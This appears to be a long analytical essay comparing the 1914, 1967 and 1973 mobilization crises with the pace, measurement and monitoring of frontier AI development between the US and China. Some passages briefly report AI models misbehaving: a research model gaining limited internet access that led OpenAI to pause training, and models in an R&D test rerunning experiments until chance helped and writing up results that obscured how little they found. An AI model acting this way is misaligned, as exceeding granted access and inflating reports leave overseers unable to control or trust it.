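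German leaders also had a longer-term fear of Russia's growing strength. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and was building railways towards the German border. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, said in May 1914 that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with his enemies' superiority, and he urged the foreign ministry to provoke a war soon. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive. The events of 25 July to 1 August look like preemption, but Germany was willing to risk them partly to prevent its enemies from gaining superiority.

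### What the leaders of 1914 knew

Van Evera blames the war on what he calls the cult of the offensive, a belief across Europe that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. In fact, machine guns, barbed wire and railways heavily favoured the defender. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to prove the attacker's advantage by arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If better rifles let everyone fire ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000, so Foch concluded that better guns favour the attack. He left out the defenders' trench and the open ground the attackers have to cross. Van Evera thinks the French could have smashed the German army at the frontier if they had stayed on the defensive.

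If leaders had understood this, a lead of two to four days would have been worth little to them. Russia could have accepted a late start, and Germany would have had less reason to fear Russia's growth. Van Evera also attributes the hurry to the call-up of reserves and the belief in secrecy, but he argues that the cult of the offensive made both look far more dangerous than they were.

In *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg disputes the popular account that mobilization timetables dragged statesmen into a war they were trying to stop. He argues that the Russians knew their early measures might provoke Germany, because otherwise they would have had no reason to hide them. Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, wrote afterwards that the war was already decided after the meeting of 24 July. Trachtenberg thinks that is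 too extreme, but he accepts that the Russians knowingly raised the stakes. The German generals' demands for action also look less like blind obedience to a schedule, given what their intelligence officers were telling them about Russia.

Herwig, in *Military Doomsday Machine*, agrees that the decision-makers recognized the dangers and knew that their choices could enlarge the conflict. An MIT course handout surmises instead that soldiers talked their governments into the preliminary measures before the politicians realized that mobilization meant war, but the secrecy is evidence against this.

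Historians have often claimed that Russia's full mobilization cut off talks that would otherwise have led to a settlement. Trachtenberg calls this "largely correct", but his most useful point is that the talks existed only because the threat of war had become real. Until 29 July, Germany's leaders thought Russia was bluffing. When Bethmann Hollweg learned of the partial mobilization, he reversed course, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he sent a telegram demanding that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Grey, too, began to press seriously for mediation only on the 29th. No government had given much thought to terms that would satisfy Austria-Hungary and leave Serbia independent. Russia ordered full mobilization fifteen hours after Bethmann Hollweg's telegram.

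Van Evera reads the same partial mobilization differently. In his account, Germany apparently decided to attack when it heard of that order, before it knew of the full one. The two readings are hard to reconcile completely, though Trachtenberg allows that a military measure can convince a rival that it must negotiate, or that war is coming and had better come now. He thinks Bethmann Hollweg felt both effects on the same night.

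Evidence about the German general staff weakens the cult of the offensive as an explanation. Trachtenberg cites the historian Stig Förster, who found that the staff had called the encirclement and destruction of the French army "absolutely unachievable" in some of its own studies. Moltke feared a long and exhausting struggle. So at least some of the generals who wanted war in 1914 did not expect an easy victory. But Van Evera's argument does not depend on that expectation, because a general who doubts he can win this year and is sure he will lose in three years has just as strong a motive to fight now.

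Two other contributors to the collection, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, think the order of the mobilizations matters much less than what each government wanted. Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it might not get another chance before Russia grew too strong. He thinks France and Russia mobilized because they rightly expected a German attack within days. If he is right, changing the mobilization timetables would not have kept the peace for long.

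Trachtenberg is more convincing about what leaders knew, and Van Evera about why they thought the risk was worth taking. Together, their accounts are more worrying than the popular story that railway timetables made the war unstoppable. Governments that understood the danger and still controlled their armies took the risk to gain a lead of a few days, whose value they had badly overestimated.

### The airfields of 1967

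In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. From 14 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser moved his army into the Sinai, the desert peninsula next to Israel. He then asked United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and on 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Egypt had sent troops into the Sinai in 1960 and withdrawn them without a fight, so Israeli officers at first took the 1967 deployment for a show of force. That became harder to believe as the deployment approached 100,000 men and Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

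Israel's army, like those of 1914, relied mainly on reservists. The government called them up in stages during the second half of May 1967, and offices, farms and bus companies lost their workers. Israel's small economy could bear this for a few weeks, but not much longer. The Israeli plan did not require an attack immediately after the call-up, so the foreign minister had time to visit Paris, London and Washington before the cabinet voted for war on 4 June.

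Israel's air force struck the next morning. According to the University of Michigan's *Operation Focus*, all but 12 of Israel's nearly 200 operational jets took part. Aeronautics Magazine's *Operation Focus* puts Egypt's losses at 186 aircraft in the first wave and another 107 in the second, at about 9.30 a.m. Israel lost about 19 planes that day. By nightfall it had also wrecked most of the Syrian and Jordanian air forces.

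A CIA memorandum from June 1967, *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces*, explains how Israel did this. Israeli pilots flew at about 150 to 500 feet, through gaps in the radar coverage, and some approached from the Mediterranean. They arrived hours after dawn, when the defenders no longer expected a raid. They generally disabled runways and radars first, which trapped the aircraft on the ground, and then made three or four passes to destroy them one by one. The CIA's analysts thought that ordinary 30-millimetre cannon, good gunnery and excellent intelligence explained most of the damage, which reporters had attributed to secret weapons. Israel attacked 25 airfields on the first day and claimed to have destroyed 440 aircraft in all.

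A parked aircraft is an unusually good target for a first strike because it can't fight or escape, and a single attacker can set fire to several in one pass. Airfields also don't move, so Israeli crews could spend years practising against mock Egyptian bases in the Negev desert, as The National Interest's *Explained* describes. Most importantly, destroying the aircraft immediately reduced Egypt's ability to hit back. Egypt had thirty Tu-16 bombers, each able to drop ten tons of bombs on an Israeli city.

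Israel was vulnerable too. Its airfields were as easy to find as Egypt's, and with only 12 jets held back, it had almost no defence if the Egyptians were already in the air. A force organized like that does very well if it strikes first but may do very badly if it waits to be attacked.

Egypt could have removed much of Israel's advantage by protecting its aircraft better. The CIA analysts were surprised to see them parked wingtip to wingtip in the open, with little camouflage and no sign of new protective walls, during a crisis that most people expected to end in war. Spreading the planes out would have taken little effort. The strike may also have done more to reduce Israel's losses than to decide who won, since American intelligence had judged in late May that Israel could defend itself against simultaneous attacks on all fronts. In Fearon's model, surprise raised Israel's chance of winning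 by less than the number of planes destroyed suggests, though it saved a great many Israeli lives.

It is doubtful that Egypt was about to attack. Menachem Begin, a member of the 1967 cabinet who later became prime minister, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai had not proved that Nasser was going to attack. The standard example of preemption is therefore a case in which Israeli ministers reasonably believed that Nasser had decided to attack, though he may never have done so.

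### The decision not to strike in 1973

After 1967 Israel held Egypt's Sinai up to the Suez Canal and Syria's Golan Heights. In the spring of 1973 it received reports that Egypt planned to cross the canal in May. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on a higher state of alert and kept it there into the summer, at a cost usually estimated in the tens of millions of dollars. No attack came. Egypt may have considered one and postponed it, in which case the warning was sound. In Israel, however, Zeira appeared to have been right and Elazar to have wasted money, which made the next alert harder to justify politically.

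In autumn 1973, Egypt announced a large exercise along the Suez Canal for the first week of October. It had held similar exercises before, and it had called up and released reservists repeatedly during the year. Israeli observers could see the guns, bridging equipment and columns of vehicles, but they took them to be part of the exercise. They attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of Israel, which had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft in September.

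These explanations were easy to accept because Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, later blamed the intelligence service for holding on to these assumptions too stubbornly. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had meanwhile settled for a smaller war. He planned to take a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and force a negotiation, which did not require long-range bombers.

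Early on 6 October a well-placed Egyptian source warned that the attack would come that day. Elazar asked for full mobilization and for permission to bomb Syria before the fighting began. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed the air strike and wanted a smaller call-up. The prime minister, Golda Meir, approved a large mobilization and refused the strike. She reasoned that Israel would need American help and might not get any if it appeared to have started the war. American officials had warned Israel against starting one, and that morning Meir assured the American ambassador that it would not.

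Golda Meir also had to worry about how a preemptive strike would look in 1973. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, observes that such a strike may destroy the evidence of the threat it heads off. If Israel had bombed Syrian bases at midday, Egypt and Syria could have said they had been holding an exercise, as Israel's own intelligence officers had been saying all week.

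The attack came at about 2 p.m., some four hours earlier than Israel expected. On the Golan Heights, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones, and fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers held the forts along the canal. Egypt moved several divisions across the canal, and Syrian tanks overran much of the southern Golan before enough reservists arrived to stop them. Israel was advancing on both fronts when the war ended, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers had died.

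Only part of Israel's losses came from its decision not to strike first. An air raid a couple of hours before the attack might have blunted the Syrian offensive, but it could have done little against Egypt, which since 1967 had built concrete shelters for its aircraft and a dense belt of missiles along the canal. More of the losses came from having reservists still at home on the morning of 6 October. Israel could have called them up days earlier without firing a shot, but it held back because it remembered May, trusted its intelligence, and feared that mobilizing would itself look like preparation for war.

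The United States began a large airlift of weapons on 14 October, the ninth day of the war, and President Richard Nixon then asked Congress for 2.2 billion dollars in emergency aid. Meir and many others concluded that restraint had helped Israel get American support. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the Soviet Union was already flying weapons to Egypt and Syria, and Washington did not want Soviet arms to prevail, whoever had fired first. Meir's decision certainly removed the best argument against helping Israel.

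### How rare preemptive wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars, which he defined as wars that broke out mainly because the attacker expected its enemy to attack soon. According to a Carnegie Council essay, he found three in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war of 1967. If mobilization crises were as explosive as accounts of 1914 suggest, there should have been many more.

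*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) examined 79 major interstate wars and concluded that states have often resorted to preemptive or preventive war. Three wars would be about 4 per cent of 79. Lindley's conclusion also covers preventive wars, however, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Carnegie Council essay calls preventive wars common, at least if one accepts the attackers' reasons. A government that strikes without immediate provocation can nearly always say it feared a future threat.

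Reiter's count of three preemptive wars could also easily change. Van Evera, who looked for preemption in 1914 as carefully as anyone, found only a modest amount, and Copeland would call the German part of that war preventive. Reclassifying the war as preventive would remove a third of Reiter's cases. A historian who gave more weight to fear in some other war might add a case.

The count shows that expecting an imminent attack is rarely the main reason a government starts a war, which is good evidence against the idea that putting two armies on alert usually leads to war by itself. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous a crisis is when a government does expect an attack. Measuring that danger would require dividing the number of preemptive wars by the number of such crises, and there have been few of those too. 1973 was one of them. Israel knew the attack was coming and had its aircraft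 ready, but the war is counted among those that did not begin with preemption.

A first-strike advantage too small to start a war alone can still contribute to wars that scholars attribute to other causes, as Fearon warned and the teaching notes in Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* repeat. A list of wars can't show that effect either. On that view, 1914 may be the typical case and 1967 the exception. The quarrel over Serbia had other causes, but fear of moving second left little time to settle it.

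### Lessons stated as testable claims

The three crises suggest six claims about how governments behave when a rival is preparing for war. Each could be false outside these cases, or false altogether.

1. Governments act on the first-strike advantage they believe in, whether or not it exists. The generals of 1914 measured delay in days and even hours, although the defender had the upper hand. A crisis exercise could test this by giving teams identical forces and different briefings about the value of speed. If both groups wait equally long, the claim is wrong.

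2. Rivals read partial preparations as the beginning of full ones. Russia's early measures in July 1914 were meant to save time and keep options open, and German officers took them as evidence that war was approaching. Bethmann Hollweg's telegram of 30 July is evidence on the other side, since a partial mobilization also pushed him towards negotiation. The claim fails if limited measures usually bring limited replies.

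3. Seeing a build-up does not reveal what it is for. Israel watched Egyptian divisions in 1967 and concluded that they were about to attack, which may have been wrong. It watched them again in 1973 and concluded that they were training, which was disastrous. If this is a general problem, better surveillance of equipment should improve estimates of strength much more than estimates of intent.

4. Plans that are hard to stop shorten diplomacy. German troops were in Luxembourg about two days after Russia ordered full mobilization, whereas Israel called up its reserves in 1967 and then waited about two weeks. The difference should appear wherever one can compare a force that has to act on being readied with one that can stand and wait.

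5. A first strike pays when it destroys exposed weapons that could otherwise hit back, and cheap protection takes much of that reward away. Egypt left its aircraft in the open in 1967 and sheltered them by 1973, when Elazar proposed to bomb Syria instead. The claim would be in trouble if states were just as eager to strike first at targets that were dispersed, hardened or unable to retaliate.

6. Restraint can buy outside support, at a price that the restrained state pays first. Israel's casualties began on 6 October and the American airlift eight days later. For the bargain to work, a powerful friend has to care who started the fighting, and the state that waits has to survive long enough for help to matter. A case in which the friend sent the same help to a state that had struck first would count against it.

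## Measurements of the pace and ownership of AI development

In 1914 an army could multiply its strength in about two weeks and its general staff knew the day it would be ready, but AI development has no such day. By early November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis had worked out where American companies planned to add data-centre capacity in 2028. It placed 70 per cent of the additions in 13 states, according to *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026). People who followed the industry could therefore know where most of this capacity would go more than a year before it was due to open. Voters also had time to object, and nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres.

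An army's mobilisation also has an end, when the last reservists arrive, but companies will keep adding data centres for as long as someone pays for them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If that continues, roughly half of the capacity in use at any time will be less than nine months old.

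Training and releasing a model takes less time than building the data centre. OpenAI released its main models four to eleven weeks apart between December 2025 and July 2026. These gaps are only a rough guide to how long training takes, because training runs can overlap and several models can share the first and longest stage. Release itself can take a couple of weeks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners on 26 June and released it generally on 9 July (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

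The last stages of AI development move at about the speed of a mobilization, but each release adds only a little to what came before. Building data centres is more like Russia's long programme of army expansion and railway building before the 1914 crisis. That programme gave Germany a motive for preventive war, but the Russian mobilization order of 30 July determined when war came.

### Points and months

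The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only about 6 points a year.

Dividing a lead in points by the yearly rate converts it into time. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, this five-point lead equals 0.36 of a year, or a little over four months of progress.

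That lead lasted about a week. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on the index. The field as a whole would normally take four months to improve by five points, but that is a poor guide to how long a particular rival needs, because its next model may be nearly finished. A government that took the November figures to mean it had four months to exploit a lead, or to attack one, would have been badly wrong.

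The rate of improvement may also be changing. Epoch AI's trend predicted a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the very top of that range and a level the central estimate does not reach until about April 2027. The best score had risen 11.5 points in the five months since Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, about twice the usual pace. Some of this could be noise, since the range for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166, and Globaia, a website that charts the index, warns that scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch recalculates them. Five months of faster progress isn't enough to establish a new trend, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the old one.

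### The Chinese lag

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both American, but the gap between American and Chinese models is more relevant to a standoff between the two countries. The table lists Chinese models that were the country's best on the index at release, and compares each release date with the date when Epoch AI's trend for the world's best models passed the same score.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Trend passed this score | Lag |
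|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5 months |

Each score is uncertain by two or three points, which is about two months of progress, so the small differences in the table mean little.

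Later estimates cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, used a different set of tests in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Neither estimate includes models that companies in either country have not released.

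China has stayed within a few months of the lead even though it has far fewer chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

In Powell's model, a state fights because it expects to lose ground. A Chinese government that has been about half a year behind for a year and expects to stay there therefore has a reason for concern, but no reason to act this month instead of next. But China has less computing capacity, and if more capacity eventually produces faster progress, it may expect to fall further behind, which would give it a preventive motive.

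### From test scores to military power

General staffs in 1914 could count a rival's divisions and guns, though they often misjudged what these could do. A score on Epoch's index is not a count of anything. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains. Epoch set one 2024 model at 130 and one 2025 model at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

The scores are not a reliable guide to ordinary work either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested the two models that top the index, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Hong and colleagues explain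 that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for the tests.

Military power also depends on particular skills, and a model that is well behind on average can still be good enough for a dangerous task. In another test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. For a spy agency trying to get into a rival's computers, that ability probably matters more than five points on the index.

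The number of chips also matters, because a state with seven times as many can run far more copies of the same model, which a comparison of single models leaves out. Armed forces then have to put the model to use. Mazarr expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to become tangible, because people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. This is plausible for new aircraft or missiles. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because an attacker can use the software as soon as it works.

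### Companies that earn money while they wait

Every day that Israel kept its reservists waiting in 1967 cost the country money, which put pressure on the cabinet to fight or stand down. A data centre that serves customers has the opposite effect, because its owner can earn revenue from the chips for as long as peace lasts. Anthropic, for example, charges 8 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and 40 dollars per million that the model produces, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

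An AI company has to keep improving its models to have much to sell, because prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Investors add to the pressure. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing public share sales at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks had fallen that week after the heads of both companies called for slower development. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, which would make a slowdown a problem for the whole economy.

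Commercial ownership therefore removes the pressure to use a force before it becomes too expensive to keep ready. But it adds pressure to keep building, which may alarm a worried rival just as much. Much of the growth also has an innocent commercial explanation, and the rival has to decide how far to believe it.

Governments can still step in quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Officially, the government had asked only for a "voluntary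 framework" that gives it access to top models up to 30 days before release.

The Commerce Department took the models away from customers but left them with Anthropic, so the withdrawal did not reduce what the United States could do with them. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington decides who may use an American model and could reserve one for its own use.

A government that could order a company to withdraw a model might also be able to order it to stop serving customers and use all of its chips for research or cyberattacks, much as governments in 1914 called up civilian reservists. Most of the hardware would already be in place, so the switch might take days or weeks, as calling up an army did. No government is known to have given such an order, and the June episode is weak evidence that one could, because restricting sales is easier than running a company's research.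 But such an order is the most plausible way for a slow commercial build-up to end in something like mobilization.

### OpenAI's pauses

The war plans of 1914 were hard to stop partway, but OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026).

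In the second, more extensive pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October, with frontier training cut off from the live internet. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a model's output on any job within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

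At the usual rate of progress, OpenAI's eleven-day pause would have set it back about 0.4 points on the index, too little to measure. Within seven weeks of restarting, OpenAI had a model that tied the index's record. The pause may have done other harm, but it did not wreck the programme, so an American or Chinese leader who was told that a short halt would throw away years of work would have good reason to doubt it.

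It is much less clear that a government could use such a pause to end a crisis. OpenAI acted alone, for its own safety reasons, and chose when to resume. Its American competitors did not have to stop, and China had not demanded anything. In Martin's account, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Two rival states would find that assurance harder to get.

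A pause in AI training is also less reassuring to a rival than a demobilization because it is easier to reverse. A state that sends its reservists home needs days or weeks to call them up again, and its rival can see the trains carrying them, whereas a company can resume a halted training run with a command. Because little is lost by stopping, a government can more easily offer a pause in a crisis.

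### Whether recursion would turn the slope into a step

In a February 2026 essay, Mazarr uses the gradual pace of AI to argue against the fear of a sudden, decisive lead. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps" rather than a few large, obvious ones. Fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex, in his view, for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains, so neither side would suddenly be ahead in everything. He thinks new training methods will probably be needed too, which would make progress even more uneven. Without a single threshold, no state would have a single moment in which it could impose its will on the rest.

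Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden and decisive lead might act on that belief even if it was wrong, and that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could change everything. At the time he saw little sign that either government thought this way. American officials believed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports on Chinese experts said they saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. His account of the American view has since become less certain. Martin describes the September calls for a slowdown as a response to technology nearing the point where it could improve itself without human oversight.

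The index mostly supports Mazarr. From December 2025 to June 2026, new records came four to eight weeks apart, and each beat the last by about one to three points. The closest thing to a sudden jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The higher-scoring of the two, o1-mini, beat the previous record by 6.6 points. That was about thirteen months of progress at the old rate, and the pace more than doubled afterwards. An April 2026 Epoch AI report found the same acceleration in some of the other measures of AI capability it examined.

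The lead from that step lasted about four months, until DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, passed o1-mini's score in January 2025. A new method can make progress much faster without leaving a rival behind if the rival can copy it or find it independently.

An intelligence recursion might be different because the method would produce further methods. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when their capabilities were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a recursion could turn a lead of months into a very large one if the leader automated its research first. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month.

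Suppose a country three months behind the leader is 3.5 points behind at today's pace. If the leader starts to progress ten times as fast and the follower does the same three months later, the gap when the follower speeds up is 35 points. That is more than the distance between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Fable 5.2. The lag is still three months, but the difference in capability is ten times as large. If points on the index turn into power, a change of that size in a few months is the kind of shift that leads to war in Powell's model.

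Slow construction offers little protection against this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. So a leap could come from existing data centres. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers still have to run experiments, which take time and chips, and this could keep a recursion well below ten times the present speed.

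Hendrycks and Khoja give a range of months to years for a recursion. Even the slow end would be quick compared with planning a data centre, and the fast end would still leave governments more time than they had in 1914, when eight days separated Austria-Hungary's ultimatum from Germany's preliminary mobilization. But these are projections about something that has never happened, and they deserve little confidence in either direction.

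There is better evidence about how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. AI already does much of the daily work of AI research. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported in May that most of the people he met at leading laboratories wrote code entirely through AI systems. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. The same article reports Anthropic's estimate that humans make less than 10% of the decisions about its research direction. Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement had not arrived but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

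These reports come from companies with products to sell. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an independent test of whether AI could make a discovery on its own. Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one AI chip running for 3,000 hours.

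GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch corrected for this and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured how little they had found. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still did not match its results, so the models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

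The test covered one discovery, on a budget that is tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". The test is good evidence that those models could not have run a recursion in the summer of 2026. The models' inflated results are another obstacle, because a system that misjudges its own experiments would build its successors on mistakes. But the test is weak evidence of how fast a recursion would go once models were good enough to start one. Mowshowitz wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

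In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for American legislation that would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside testers would examine such models, and the government could block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause.

The wait would break a recursion into separate stages, with time to examine each model before it contributed to another. At today's pace, 60 to 90 days of progress amounts to 2.3 to 3.5 points, which is most or all of the American lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's estimate. One such wait could let China almost catch up if its companies did not wait too. An American government that thought the race decisive would be reluctant to accept that risk, and a Chinese government would want proof that the Americans were waiting.

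## What outsiders can observe of a rival's progress

If American companies promised to wait 60 to 90 days between models, China would have trouble checking whether they did, because a company can start a training run without telling anyone outside its staff. Russia, by contrast, could not keep its call-up secret in 1914, because it had to put up posters telling reservists to report.

Outsiders can see data centres, the power lines that feed them, large purchases of chips, and the models that companies release. A government can use these to estimate how much computing its rival could do. To tell how close the rival is to an intelligence recursion, it would also need to know about the rival's algorithms, training data, unreleased models and the purpose of particular training runs, which are far harder to learn about.

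### Counting fans from orbit

Large data centres are easy to find because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains, it is hard to hide the chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of chips and other equipment from overheating. Epoch's analysts search satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack.

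Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organization estimates computing capacity from a photograph. Epoch counts and measures the cooling fans, then uses specifications for hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so this gives the power available to the chips. If Epoch doesn't know which chips are inside, it assumes the owner installed the kind it was buying a quarter earlier, and converts power into computing capacity on that basis. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity.

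In principle, the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure to compare it with, the estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, and Epoch expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the analysts had adjusted their model to fit the same reference figures. They have also made larger mistakes, as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

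Sites missing from Epoch's database are a bigger problem than misjudged ones. Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch also expects to miss many sites under 100 megawatts, and outside the United States it often has no building permits. Still, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts one Chinese data centre, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

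Outsiders can use chip sales to cross-check other evidence of a rival's progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Spy agencies presumably learn more than Epoch, because they have their own satellites and can intercept messages.

An error of 40 per cent matters little when one country has seven times as much capacity as the other. But Epoch's analysts often can't tell which company uses a site, because rental deals tend to be secret. Photographs also can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

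### Two tests of compute as an indicator

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for regulating AI by the compute used to train it. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without exposing the developer's trade secrets. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and two later events have confirmed this.

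DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, having built it with considerably less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Its developers credited this partly to better algorithms. Arnold's commentary for AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, which reported that senior policymakers under both Biden and Trump said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence had failed to warn them. That inference is a bit shaky, since officials don't always read their warnings or admit to having received them. But anyone who judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have underrated it. R1 was also an easy case for outsiders, because DeepSeek announced the model itself.

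In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. Anthropic had made a similar correction in early 2025, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

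In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. In reply, Vladimir Nesov, another user, halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He also pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

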